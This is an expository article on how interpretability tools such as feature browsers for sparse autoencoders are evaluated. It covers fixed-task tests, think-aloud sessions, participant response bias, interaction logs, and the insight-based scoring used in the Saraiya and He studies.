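# Insight-based and long-term evaluation of interpretability tools

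## Why tools for exploring models are hard to evaluate

An interpretability tool, or model-inspection tool, is software for examining the internals, outputs or errors of a trained machine-learning model. Engineers design a neural network's training without choosing what the network learns, and its internal numbers have no labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines interpretability as the attempt to find out what such a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. In the mid-2010s, researchers did much of this by hand, looking at single neurons in small language networks and reporting the ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

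Models have become too large for that approach, so software now does most of the collecting and sorting. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin, lets visitors search about 50 million components of models from Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and others. Other tools have narrower audiences. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, which helps practitioners see which learned concepts go with a text classifier's mistakes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that makes two research techniques available to people with no background in machine learning. Users of all these tools often start without a definite question and look around until something catches their attention, which makes it hard to measure whether the tools are any good.

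### Reading a feature

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. The individual numbers rarely stand for one idea each. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, describe in *Towards Monosemanticity* a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To get at cleaner units they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite the list of activations x as a sum of simpler parts:

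x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each f(x) measures how strongly that direction is present for the current token. The autoencoder usually has many more directions than the list has numbers, but training pushes nearly all of the f's to zero for any one token. In Kerrigan and colleagues' example, a news classifier, 768 numbers become a mixture of at most eight of 6,144 possible directions. Each direction is a feature and ideally stands for one concept.

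Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn, so they have to work out afterwards what its features represent. Suppose a researcher opens the page for one feature in a feature browser. The page lists the texts on which the feature fires most strongly, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The researcher reads a dozen snippets, sees that they are all in Arabic, and guesses that the feature stands for Arabic script. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe this kind of research as a cycle of breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess against the model's behaviour. A researcher who has only read snippets has not yet tested the guess.

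Bricken and colleagues thoroughly tested one such guess, that a feature represented Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using it. But the feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different Arabic feature did. The guess was close but slightly wrong, and finding that out took statistics over millions of tokens. Bricken and colleagues had also picked an easy case, because the Unicode standard lists which characters are Arabic, and no similar list exists for checking a feature for text about fantasy games.

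Guesses about what a feature represents can be even less accurate. Neuronpedia's page for one feature of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, gives two explanations written by language models: "Arabic words and phrases" and "terms related to spiritual enlightenment and practices". Both would fit a handful of Arabic devotional passages, but only the first would fit an Arabic football report. *Announcing Neuronpedia* warns that the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, and gives this as the reason for a function that lets users test a feature themselves.

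The snippets that activate a feature may not reveal how often it fails to activate on similar text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Among 1,347 features that an automated score rated as highly interpretable, 82 (about 6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations do not explain these failures, because human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples. The figure for features in general could differ, because Tian and colleagues first excluded nearly four-fifths of their sample, mostly features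 that were too rare or that stopped activating when the text was shortened.

### The fixed-task test

The standard way to evaluate an interactive tool is a fixed-task test. An evaluator writes questions with known answers, has people answer them using the tool, and measures their speed and accuracy, often comparing the results with those of a second group using a rival tool. For example, people using a feature browser might have to identify which of ten features fires on sports results.

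A careful test of this kind can show that a change caused a difference in results. The experimenter changes one factor, holds the others as steady as possible and measures the result, as Carpendale (2008) explains in *Evaluating Information Visualizations*, a guide to methods for studying graphical data tools. Statistical tests then estimate how easily chance could have produced the difference. Fixed tasks also expose problems that developers cannot see. Plaisant (2004), in *The Challenge of Information Visualization Evaluation*, describes DataMap, an interactive map for US census data. After many laboratory demonstrations, its makers were confident that an average person could use it after a minute or two of instruction. When the Census Bureau tested it with untrained people, many had trouble getting started, some did not know how to read the scatterplot, and some dismissed the tool as too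 complicated. The makers' colleagues simplified the opening screen in response.

Plaisant objects to what laboratory tasks leave out. These tasks have to be short, or at least predictable in length, and specific enough to score. Plaisant cites a survey of about fifty user studies, which found that experimenters mostly asked people to locate and identify things, and rarely asked them to compare, cluster or correlate. Yet people value visualization for answering "questions you didn't know you had". An evaluator cannot write down such a question beforehand, let alone its answer. With a feature browser, for example, "find the Arabic-script feature" becomes a usable task only after somebody has found that feature and checked it. The task then measures how fast people can find it again. That is useful for evaluating a search box, but it is weak evidence of whether a browser helps people notice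 features that nobody expected.

These tools are also hard to evaluate because exploration can take a long time. Plaisant describes biologists who study one dataset for weeks or months, moving between several programs and returning to earlier views with new ideas. A one-hour session captures none of this, and its participants are often novices still learning the controls. Important discoveries are also so rare that most sessions would contain none, however good the tool. When one does occur, it may be impossible to attribute to a particular program. Carpendale adds that an insight can come hours, days or weeks after someone closes the tool, and that what counts as an insight probably varies between people.

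Carpendale traces these difficulties to a trade-off, described by the social scientist Joseph McGrath, between results that generalize to other people, precise measurement, and realism. No method achieves all three at once. A laboratory experiment gains precision by giving up realism, and can miss an effect as a result. In one study that Carpendale cites, an animated transition between a subway map and a street map showed little benefit in a quiet laboratory but considerable benefit in a noisy, distracting setting.

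Making the tasks harder helps only up to a point. In 2003 Plaisant and Jean-Daniel Fekete ran a contest in which developers applied their tools to three pairs of tree-shaped datasets, with about 40 general tasks and some open-ended ones from the subject area. None of the eight entries used the evolutionary tree, probably because its realistic tasks were complex and required working with biologists, and the answers for the other datasets were too vague for the judges to compare. In *Inferential Tasks as an Evaluation Technique for Visualization*, Suh and colleagues (2022) propose tasks that require participants to combine what they have learned with new observations, but that still have right and wrong answers an experimenter can analyse statistically. This answers the complaint that laboratory tasks are trivial, but the evaluator must know the correct answers first. Suh and colleagues offer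 the tasks as a complement to open-ended study.

### Usability, understanding, insight and discovery

Someone who calls a feature browser "good" could mean several things. Usability is how easily a person can operate the tool. Understanding is how much they correctly learn about the model. An insight is a distinct observation that a user reports, and it may be trivial or false. A discovery is a finding that is new to the field and holds up when checked independently. Plaisant makes a broader distinction between usability, which researchers can measure in a laboratory, and utility, which they can assess only with real users who have real problems.

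The example of the researcher with the Arabic snippets shows that usability, insight, understanding and discovery don't always occur together. The page opened quickly and the highlighting was clear, so usability was high. The researcher also gained an insight, that the feature stands for Arabic script. But if they now believe that it fires on all Arabic text, they have misunderstood it, and the page may have contained nothing to correct them. Even a perfect account of the feature would not be a discovery if others had already published it.

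Expert users can like a tool and still not understand what it shows them, as Kerrigan and colleagues found when they gave SAEfarer to five PhD students who worked on interpretability. Each student explored a news classifier for 30 minutes. They liked the tool and found its main way of ranking features clear and helpful, but some also found features that made no sense to them or whose behaviour they could not reproduce. This was partly because the tool showed only a few tokens around each activation. Text outside the snippet could influence the feature, so pasting the snippet into the test box might give a different result. The other cause was the autoencoder itself. One student called SAEfarer "a nice tool, for sure" but limited by the quality of the features it had to show. A study of five people cannot establish how common such problems are.

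The measures diverged more clearly in a larger experiment with PatchLens. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 non-experts to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built, and then gave them 13 multiple-choice questions. PatchLens users reported less mental demand (a median of 7 against 8 on a ten-point scale). They also explored far more, with 21 of 32 writing at least one prompt from scratch, against 1 of 29 in the other group. On the knowledge test they averaged 7.44 correct answers against 8.66, but the difference is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers to 0.34 more. The two groups gave almost the same ratings of how well they could explain the material.

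Lincroft and colleagues limited the test questions to things that either tool could teach. This was fair, but it meant that participants got no credit for anything they learned solely from their own experiments. One question also depended on the word "weights", which the guided part of PatchLens never used, so a participant might have understood the idea and still missed the answer. Without that question, the gap shrank to 0.91.

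An insight can also fall well short of a discovery. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy graduate students try the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate states into words. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, asked the model for the female counterpart of "pilot" and saw "steward" rank highly in several intermediate layers before the model gave a different answer. The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model's general behaviour. A study that counted insights would count this one in the technique's favour, although nobody yet knew whether the observation held for a second prompt.

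### Letting the user choose the question

Visualization researchers have developed evaluation methods that do not require correct answers to be set in advance. In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they use the tool, and the evaluator records it. Carpendale notes that this feels unnatural to most people, but that hearing their plans and frustrations is often worth the loss of realism. In *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, Saraiya, North and Duca replaced predetermined tasks with the insights users report, which evaluators can count and experts can rate for importance. Long-term case studies follow a few experts through weeks or months of their own work. Shneiderman and Plaisant describe this method in *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* and propose judging a tool by how experts use it and whether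 they achieve their own goals.

These methods come much closer to what people do with a feature browser. It is less clear whether they can support the claim toolmakers most want to make, which is that their tools speed up research. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, for example, presents the website as a platform for accelerating research. To test that claim, an evaluator would need to know what the same researchers would have found without the tool, and how much later.

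## Recording what experts say and do

When participants choose their own questions, the evaluator has no answer key to mark them against and has to rely on a record of the session. This usually combines the participant's speech while thinking aloud with an interaction log, an automatic, time-stamped list of what the participant clicked, opened or typed. Both can mislead, since people sometimes invent reasons for what they did or praise a tool because its builder is sitting beside them, and the log leaves out what they were thinking.

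### A session from start to finish

To test whether a feature browser helps researchers notice things they did not expect, an evaluator first recruits people who can tell an interesting feature from a dull one and who have their own reasons to look, since they won't be given a question. He, Micallef and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing the Quality of Insight by Interactions*, describe open-ended sessions with MediSyn, a tool that shows which drugs work against which tumour mutations. Their participants typed insights as notes instead of speaking them, but most of the procedure still applies. After a pilot with two people, they recruited 16 more from a cancer research institute. Two of the 16 quit partway, one because he or she wanted to study how common mutations are, which MediSyn did not cover, and the other because he or she felt unable to write notes. The results therefore come from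 the 14 people who were comfortable enough with the tool to finish, which may make it look slightly better than it is.

The next step is to train the participants. In the MediSyn study by He and colleagues, participants clicked through a 12-step tutorial and then tried the tool until they felt ready, which took about 20 minutes in total. Some were probably still learning after that, since the median time to write a note fell from nearly eight minutes for the first to under four for the second, and two participants called the tool difficult at first.

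Participants in a spoken session also have to practise thinking aloud, because most people, and students especially, expect to explain themselves to a listener. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) recommends warm-up problems to break this habit, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Somebody doing this properly says fragments of the calculation as they come to mind, such as "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty", without explaining the method.

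Before exploration begins, the evaluator asks what the participant hopes to find out. The answers later help show which insights were unexpected. Saraiya et al. had participants list all their questions beforehand. He et al. let participants type in a new question at any time, because they expected people to think of more once they knew the tool. However, they graded an insight as unexpected only if it went beyond the participant's latest task, so an idea that came up during exploration counted as planned once the participant had entered it as a task. For example, one participant began with "investigate Myeloma", read another user's note, and then typed in a new task that compared myeloma with a form of leukaemia. An evaluator could avoid this problem by asking for questions at the start and marking any later ones as additions.

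The participant then explores freely. In a study by He and colleagues, participants had no time limit but were asked for at least five notes, each containing more than a simple reading of the chart. A quota keeps people working, but it makes the number of insights a poor measure of the tool.

The evaluator mostly stays quiet during this part. If the participant stops talking, a neutral prompt such as "please keep talking" is enough. Asking "Why did you open that feature?" is worse because the participant then has to give an explanation, and asking "Do you see a pattern there?" suggests that there is one.

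The evaluator records the screen, the participant's voice and the interaction log on one clock, so that a remark like "that's odd" can be traced to what was on the screen at the time. Cutler (2025) presents a system that automates much of this work for crowdsourced think-aloud studies. It transcribes participants' speech and displays it with the logged events and a reconstruction of what each person saw. Cutler compared crowdsourced sessions with laboratory ones and judged crowdsourcing a workable way to run such studies at scale. Crowdsourcing is less useful to a team that needs participants who already understand the internals of language models, because few people do.

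The evaluator leaves the interview or questionnaire until the end, because asking its questions earlier would steer the exploration. When He and colleagues asked for feedback, three participants said they had learned something new about drug sensitivity, and two said they had found only what they already knew. Researchers still have to turn the recordings into a list of separate insights, which is difficult.

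### Which spoken reports to trust

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists treated what people say about their own thinking as a source of ideas, not as evidence. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that this view lumped together several kinds of report. In their model, people can reliably report what they are attending to at the moment because it is already in short-term memory. If they are asked for information that was never there, they have to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

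Ericsson and Simon sorted spoken reports into three levels by how much extra work the speaker has to do:

- At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person simply says it. A researcher in a feature browser might read a highlighted token aloud.
- At Level 2, the thought is in some other form, such as an image, and the person has to put it into words. The researcher might look at a chart and say "two humps".
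- At Level 3, the person has to select, infer or produce something that they would not otherwise have attended to. Drivers do this when an experimenter asks them to call out every hazard on the road, and so does a researcher who has to give a reason for each click.

Thinking aloud covers the first two levels. Reasons belong to Level 3, and for many everyday actions a person may have no stored reason to report. Ericsson and Simon cite experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people who explained their own behaviour afterwards were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced it.

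Specific answers are also stronger evidence than general ones. Ericsson and Simon point out that if an experimenter asks whether someone solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals, a "yes" is weak evidence, since the person could easily say it without remembering anything about the solution. If the person immediately names particular goals, and these fit the problem and the other evidence about how they solved it, the report is much harder to explain away. Similarly, a recording of a participant forming a hypothesis while using a feature browser is more useful to an evaluator than the participant's statement that the browser "helped me form hypotheses".

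Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that thinking aloud does not affect performance, but that explaining one's thoughts does. The 2011 meta-analysis *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* by Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke during a task and people who did it silently, with nearly 3,500 participants. For plain thinking aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. This held after Fox and colleagues accounted for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. Speaking of any kind tended to make the task take longer.

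The improvement from explaining makes it harder to credit insights to a tool. An evaluator who keeps asking "why?" may lead participants to notice things they would have missed in their normal work, and the tool will get the credit. Giving both groups the same prompts makes a comparison between two tools fairer, but each group may still have more insights than it would in ordinary use. Talking also takes time, so participants will probably get through fewer features in a session of fixed length than they would if they worked silently. Speeds from a think-aloud session are therefore a poor guide to speeds in normal work.

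Fox and colleagues' result fits the theory well, although one of the theory's two originators co-wrote the meta-analysis. The result also comes from tasks on which performance can be scored, unlike open-ended exploration. Some experiments have found that talking hinders people, mainly when they are recognizing faces or solving puzzles whose answer comes suddenly. Noticing an odd feature might sometimes be more like solving those puzzles than like multiplying. Even when talking doesn't disturb thinking, the record is incomplete. Ericsson and Simon themselves say that people thinking aloud leave out much of the knowledge and processing behind what they do, so an evaluator should not assume that people didn't think of something because they didn't mention it.

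### Reports given afterwards, and sessions in pairs

An evaluator can also let the participant work in silence and ask about it later. This retrospective report can't interfere with the exploration or lengthen it, but it depends on memory. Ericsson and Simon note that after a series of similar problems, people remember little of what they were thinking on any one of them. Practice makes this worse, because steps that have become automatic leave less to remember.

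Many experimenters also make the mistake of asking for a general account, with questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" People answer from whatever they happen to recall, which may not be typical. It is safer to ask about a single episode soon after it happened. For the feature browser, the evaluator might replay the half-minute before an insight and ask what the participant remembers thinking. Speech recorded at the time is still better evidence of the order in which ideas came, while later reports are more useful for filling in stretches where the participant went quiet.

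Those quiet stretches are common because people talk less when they are absorbed in a task, so a prompt may interrupt them at the point of greatest interest. Pair analytics avoids prompting by giving the participant someone to talk to. *Joint Action Theory and Pair Analytics* (Arias-Hernandez, Kaastra and Fisher, 2011) describes a session with two people at one computer. A subject expert, who knows the data, decides what to look at, and a tool expert operates the software. Neither has the other's expertise, so they have to tell each other what they want and what they see. In a study of an interpretability tool, a toxicologist who wants to know why a classifier flags harmless compounds might direct an engineer operating the feature browser.

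Arias-Hernandez and colleagues tried this with four aircraft maintenance experts who were struggling to explain why some aircraft models in an airline's fleet had more unscheduled downtime than others. Each spent about two hours with a tool expert, using the commercial charting program Tableau to analyze more than 90,000 maintenance records. The pairs kept talking without prompting, even when the work was hard.

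The conversation also revealed a fault in the display. One subject expert asked for a bar chart sorted by the city that flights had left from. The tool expert pressed the sort button, nothing seemed to happen, and they pressed it again, muttering "I don't know how it is sorting it there". Tableau had sorted the bars, but by the total for each destination, which the chart did not show. The researchers could tell from the muttering that the chart had confused an experienced user, whereas a log would have recorded only two clicks on the sort button.

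The pilot had no group working alone, and Arias-Hernandez and colleagues left it to future experiments to compare pairs with solo think-aloud sessions. Partners also explain themselves to each other, and Ericsson and Simon expect explaining to change thinking. A pair may therefore find more than either person would have found alone, and part of the credit will belong to the partner. The subject expert never touches the controls, so the session doesn't test whether they could use the tool without help. Pair analytics suits a study of how experts reason with a tool, or a team that mainly wants its data analysed. *Pair Analytics in a Visual Analytics Context* (Fisher and Kasik, 2023) presents it as useful for both purposes.

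### When the builder runs the session

The tool's builder is the easiest person to recruit as the tool expert or the evaluator, but participants can usually tell what the builder is hoping for. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal what a researcher wants to find, and participants who notice them often try to be helpful.

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured how large this effect can be in research on human-computer interaction (HCI). They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, 200 of them students at an elite scientific institute and 250 of them auto rickshaw drivers. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones, described one phone as using "my new player", and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. Of the 200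 participants in this experiment, 103 preferred her phone, about 2.5 times as many as the 41 who preferred the other, and 56 saw no difference.

The ratio was 1.7 to 1 when a local Indian interviewer questioned students and 5 to 1 when a foreign interviewer questioned rickshaw drivers through a translator. With 50 people in each group, the difference between these ratios could have been due to chance.

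In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. Only 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse video when the interviewer claimed neither, and 18 of 50 did when the local interviewer claimed it. When the foreign interviewer claimed it, 27 of 50 preferred it and 19 preferred the better one. A researcher who had only the last group's answers could not have told that the claimed video was worse. The foreign interviewer always had a translator with her, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of her status from the effect of having a second person there.

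Interpretability researchers mostly test their tools on people like themselves, so the students are the closer comparison. The students were much harder to sway, but the number who preferred the bad video still rose from 1 in 50 to 10 in 50 when the interviewer claimed credit for it.

Participants' comments were no help in spotting the bias. One student watched two identical videos and praised the interviewer's for having a better frame rate and less blur. Dell and colleagues concluded that people seemed to believe what they said and were not just being polite. A thoughtful, technically detailed compliment in a think-aloud recording is therefore weak evidence that a tool is good.

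Dell and colleagues measured stated preferences, not insights. The same wish to please would probably lead people to explore for longer, or to report observations they would otherwise have thought too trivial to mention, but the experiment does not test this. A builder can also affect the insights directly, because they know where the interesting features are and find it hard not to react when somebody scrolls past one.

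Dell and colleagues mainly advise interviewers to distance themselves from what they are testing, most simply by having someone else run the session and by presenting two tools without saying whose they are. They also recommend reducing differences in status between interviewer and participant, asking for facts instead of opinions, and checking what people say against other kinds of data. In a test of a feature browser, "What did you find out about this feature?" is a better question than "Did you find this view useful?", because the evaluator can check the answer. These steps don't remove the problem entirely, because participants who aren't told the purpose of a study tend to guess it and behave accordingly.

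### Matching logged actions to insights

An interaction log is one of those other kinds of data. It is easy to collect and does not depend on what participants remember or how polite they are. In *Capturing reasoning process through user interaction*, Dou, Ribarsky and Chang (2010) note that researchers have reconstructed some of an expert's reasoning from such records, but that no general principle explains when this works.

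Logs are more informative when researchers match them to the insights people reported. In 2016 Guo and colleagues gave every participant the same open-ended task in a visual analysis tool, then compared how often each person took each type of action with how many insights they produced. According to He and colleagues' summary of the results, people who explored more reported more facts, and people who filtered more reported fewer.

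He and colleagues wanted to know about the quality of insights as well as their number. Their 14 participants wrote 86 notes. Of these, 27 were requests for data or suggestions about the interface, which left 59 insights. For each insight, the researchers traced the log back to where the participant had started with a fresh selection of drugs, mutations or tumours. This gave only 37 trails, because some led to several insights. The shortest had only a couple of selections before the note, and the longest had 60 or 70 actions. The researchers found seven recurring patterns in the trails.

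| Pattern | What the participant did | Participants (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Selected items from the main list, then looked at what they connected to | 11 |
| Drill-down | Selected items from the main list, then opened the details of particular drug effects | 9 |
| Probing | Added items found in the chart or in a note, then looked at what they connected to | 8 |
| Referencing | Added items, then read other people's notes about them | 7 |
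| Annotating | Selected items and wrote a note straight away | 7 |
| Sampling | Added items found in the chart or in a note, then opened the details | 6 |
| Expanding | Selected items, opened the details, then went back to the wider connections | 3 |

Drill-down and sampling resemble patterns that Guo and colleagues had found with a different tool, so at least some of these habits are not unique to MediSyn.

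Two of the authors then graded each insight from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how unexpected it was and its domain value (its importance to the field). People who did more sampling tended to have more unexpected insights, with a rank correlation of 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those who did more drilling down tended to have more valuable ones, with a correlation of 0.37. Both correlations come from 14 people. He and colleagues also tested many pairs of actions and qualities, so a few strong-looking results were likely by chance alone. To allow for this, they required a p-value below 0.003, which none of the correlations met. The two above had p-values of 0.024 and 0.081, so they are suggestions for a larger study to test.

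A later study had many more participants, but it used a different tool and asked a slightly different question. He, Vuong and Jacucci (2022), in *Characterizing Visualization Insights through Entity-Based Interaction*, had 158 crowdsourced participants use a tool for exploring carbon dioxide emissions, and trained machine-learning models to predict from the log what kind of insight a person had written. The predictions agreed with human coders only slightly on whether an insight was an overview or a detail, and fairly well on its category. The models did better when they used the parts of the chart that participants had cited as evidence, so this evidence seems to be a better guide to an insight than the clicks that came before it. He, Vuong and Jacucci also warn that the links between actions and insights may depend on the dataset and the tool.

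Even a strong correlation would not show that a feature of the tool had caused the insights. In the MediSyn study, He and colleagues compared the three participants whose insights had the highest average domain value with the three whose insights had the lowest. All of the top three drilled down into the details panel, seven times in total, while only one of the bottom three did, twice. But the top three also drew more on their own knowledge of cancer, especially in their first notes, and spent nearly twice as long on each insight (about eight and a half minutes, against just over four and a half). An expert who knows which drug effects are puzzling will open their details and will also write better notes, so the panel might have contributed nothing to the value of the insights.

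The order of events can also be misleading. A participant may open the details to check an idea they already have before writing it down. In the log, the click comes before the insight and looks like its source. Recorded speech can settle this if the participant mentions the idea before clicking.

Other correlations may partly result from how the measures were defined. He et al. counted an action as exploring when the participant added something they had come across in the chart or a note, and counted an insight as unexpected when it went beyond the task the participant had typed in. People who stray from their initial task will tend to score highly on both, regardless of the tool.

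Guo and colleagues' result about filtering has a similar weakness. People may filter mostly when they already know what they want, or when they are lost in too much data, so the result alone does not justify removing the filters. If they are lost, removing the filters would make things worse. An evaluator could test the effect of removing them by randomly giving some participants a version of the tool without filters and comparing the two groups' insights.

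## Counting and rating insights

When Saraiya and colleagues ran a pilot in which five people explored data out loud, the observations came so quickly that the researchers decided to videotape every later session. To compare tools, an evaluator has to turn recordings like these into numbers by deciding which remarks are insights and how valuable each one is.

### From remarks to scores

For Saraiya and colleagues, an insight is any single thing that a participant notices in the data and mentions while thinking aloud. They call it "a unit of discovery", although "discovery" means much less here than it does in science. Coders record eight characteristics:

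- Observation: what the participant noticed. Coders count each participant's distinct observations.
- Time: how long the participant took to reach the insight, leaving out the initial training.
- Domain value: how important the insight is, on a scale from 1 to 5 applied by a subject expert. Trivial observations generally get 1 or 2, insights about a particular process get 3, and those that confirm, reject or create a hypothesis get 4 or 5.
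- Hypotheses: whether the insight leads the participant to a new hypothesis and a direction for research.
- Directed or unexpected: whether it answers a question the participant listed at the start.
- Correctness: whether the participant read the display properly. A subject expert and a visualization expert judge this together.
- Breadth or depth: whether it is a general overview or a focused, detailed point.
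- Category: whether it concerns the overall distribution of the data, a pattern, a group of items or the details of particular items.

Saraiya and colleagues devised this scheme for gene data but expected it to work in other fields. In the invented session below, a researcher inspects one feature of a language model. Before starting, the researcher says they want to know which words activate the feature and what kind of text those words come from. The feature browser uses darker shading for tokens that activate the feature more strongly.

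| Minute | Remark | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "It's firing on 'shall' in every one of these." | Value 1, directed, depth, details |
| 3 | "They're nearly all contracts." | Value 2, directed, breadth, overview |
| 5 | "How do I get more examples?" | Not an insight, because it is about the tool |
| 6 | "Huh, 'must', in a recipe." | Value 2, directed, depth, details |
| 8 | "It's always stronger the first time the word comes up." | Value 3, unexpected, breadth, patterns |
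| 9 | "It's weakest on 'must', that's the darkest one." | Value 1, directed, depth, details, incorrect |
| 11 | "So maybe it's obligation, not law. Then it should fire on 'have to' in a text message." | Value 5, directed, breadth, groups, hypothesis |

The researcher has six insights with a total domain value of 14, and reaches the first after two minutes. Several of these codes are debatable. The recipe surprised the researcher, but it counts as directed because it answers a question they asked at the start. The last remark contains a guess and a prediction, which another coder might count separately. The coders also have to decide whether to include the misread shading in the total, which would be 13 without it. They cannot yet mark the idea about obligation as correct or incorrect, because nobody has tried it on a text message.

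### Five tools for gene data

In 2005, Saraiya and colleagues used this scheme to compare five tools for analysing microarrays, which measure the activity of large numbers of genes at once. They recruited 30 volunteers from a university, all with at least a bachelor's degree in a biological field and some knowledge of microarrays. Each person used one tool on one of three datasets, and two people tried each of the 15 combinations.

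The time-series dataset covered 1,060 genes in human cells, measured at five points during an influenza infection. The virus dataset covered the responses of 861 genes to three strains of influenza. The lupus dataset covered 170 genes in 48 patients with the disease and 42 healthy people.

None of the participants had used their assigned tool before. After a 15-minute tutorial, they listed their questions and explored until they felt they would learn nothing more. Every 10 to 15 minutes, they estimated what percentage of the total potential insight they had gained.

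| Tool | Main display | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Clusterview (free) | A heat map, which is a grid of coloured cells with a row for each gene | Fastest to a first insight, and short sessions |
| TimeSearcher (free) | Line graphs that users search by drawing boxes over them | Fairly quick to a first insight, with over twice as many insights on the time series as on the other datasets |
| HCE (free) | A heat map that puts similar rows and columns side by side | Fewest insights and lowest total value overall, but the best results on the virus data |
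| Spotfire (commercial) | Many linked types of chart | Most insights and highest total value |
| GeneSpring (commercial) | The widest range of charts | Slowest to a first insight, with sessions about twice as long as Clusterview's |

GeneSpring's result shows why a list of features is a poor guide to what people will learn. With suitable data, GeneSpring could have addressed all 31 of the different questions participants came up with, and Clusterview only 11. But two of the six GeneSpring users gave up after 45 minutes of trying to learn the program, and most of the others were too busy learning the controls to get beyond simple observations.

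HCE's low overall score was partly due to one default setting and a short tutorial. By default, HCE rearranged the columns to put similar ones together, which scrambled the order of the time points and mixed the lupus patients with the healthy people. Users could turn this off, but the tutorial had not mentioned it, and none of the four people who most needed to turn it off thought to do so. Two HCE users also made the study's only incorrect observations, perhaps because they read the colour scale backwards or misunderstood the rearrangement. On the virus data, where column order mattered less, HCE's users had the highest insight value and five unexpected insights.

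HCE had the lowest total value, but its users varied so much that only GeneSpring's total was significantly lower than Spotfire's. Any result for one tool on one dataset comes from two people, so HCE's success with the virus data could reflect two unusually observant users. Saraiya and colleagues recommended reading the results as general tendencies.

Only a few insights led to hypotheses. Spotfire's users produced three, one for each dataset, and Clusterview's users produced some for the virus and lupus data. One participant noticed that part of the time series rose and fell in a regular cycle, looked for genes that behaved the same way earlier but found none, and suggested several explanations involving the immune system. The participant said the pattern would justify follow-up experiments. Toolmakers would most like to count insights of this kind, but the 30 sessions produced too few for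 a statistical comparison between tools.

### Expertise and the feeling of having learned

Saraiya and colleagues expected experienced biologists to gain more than novices, and thought experience in software development might help too. They detected no difference between the groups in the number of insights, their value or the hypotheses they led to. They attribute this to the tools displaying numerical patterns without linking them to what the genes do, which gave experts little chance to use what they knew.

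That is plausible, but the study could easily have missed a real difference. It had only 30 participants, spread over 15 combinations of tool and dataset, and none worked on their own data. Novices also needed more prompting to comment, and the prompting may have brought out observations they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The result is not a good reason to test an interpretability tool on novices when its intended users are researchers.

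Novices gave higher estimates of how much they had learned than the other groups, and software developers gave lower ones. The tools also affected these estimates. On the lupus data, Clusterview users and Spotfire users gained about the same amount of insight, but the Spotfire users felt they had learned much more, while the Clusterview users suspected they were missing something.

With Spotfire and GeneSpring, participants' estimates kept rising after they had stopped reporting new insights. Saraiya and colleagues suggest that seeing the same data in several kinds of chart made people more confident in what they had found and more confident that they had not missed much. Some of this could be real learning that a count of new observations leaves out, since a researcher who confirms a pattern in a second chart has better grounds for believing it. But people might also become more confident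 after looking at many charts that share the same flaw. Across the five tools, the final estimates roughly matched the total value of the insights, so they have some use, but they are too easily influenced by a tool's design to replace the coded insights.

Saraiya and colleagues describe three main limits of their study. Most people used a tool for less than two hours, far less time than biologists normally spend on a dataset. The participants had not produced the data and had little interest in it, so they mostly looked for general effects. They reported so few detailed insights that the researchers stopped analysing breadth and depth. Everybody was new to their tool, so the scores measure early use. The researchers chose new users deliberately, because biologists often decide whether to adopt a tool based on their first experience with it, but the ranking might change among people who had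 used the tools for a year. Saraiya and colleagues recommended following researchers through their own experiments, and later did a study that lasted months.

### How scoring rules change the winner

Suppose the users of feature browser A report 12 insights with a mean domain value of 1.5, and the users of browser B report five with a mean value of 4. Browser A has more insights, but B has a higher total value, 20 to 18. If A's users had reported two more insights with the same mean value, A's total would have been 21, and A would have led on both measures.

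Total domain value can be misleading because five trivial observations count as much as one important hypothesis. Most researchers would value the hypothesis that a feature represents obligation more than five remarks like "It's firing on 'shall'". Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting how many insights received each value, so that readers can decide how to weigh them.

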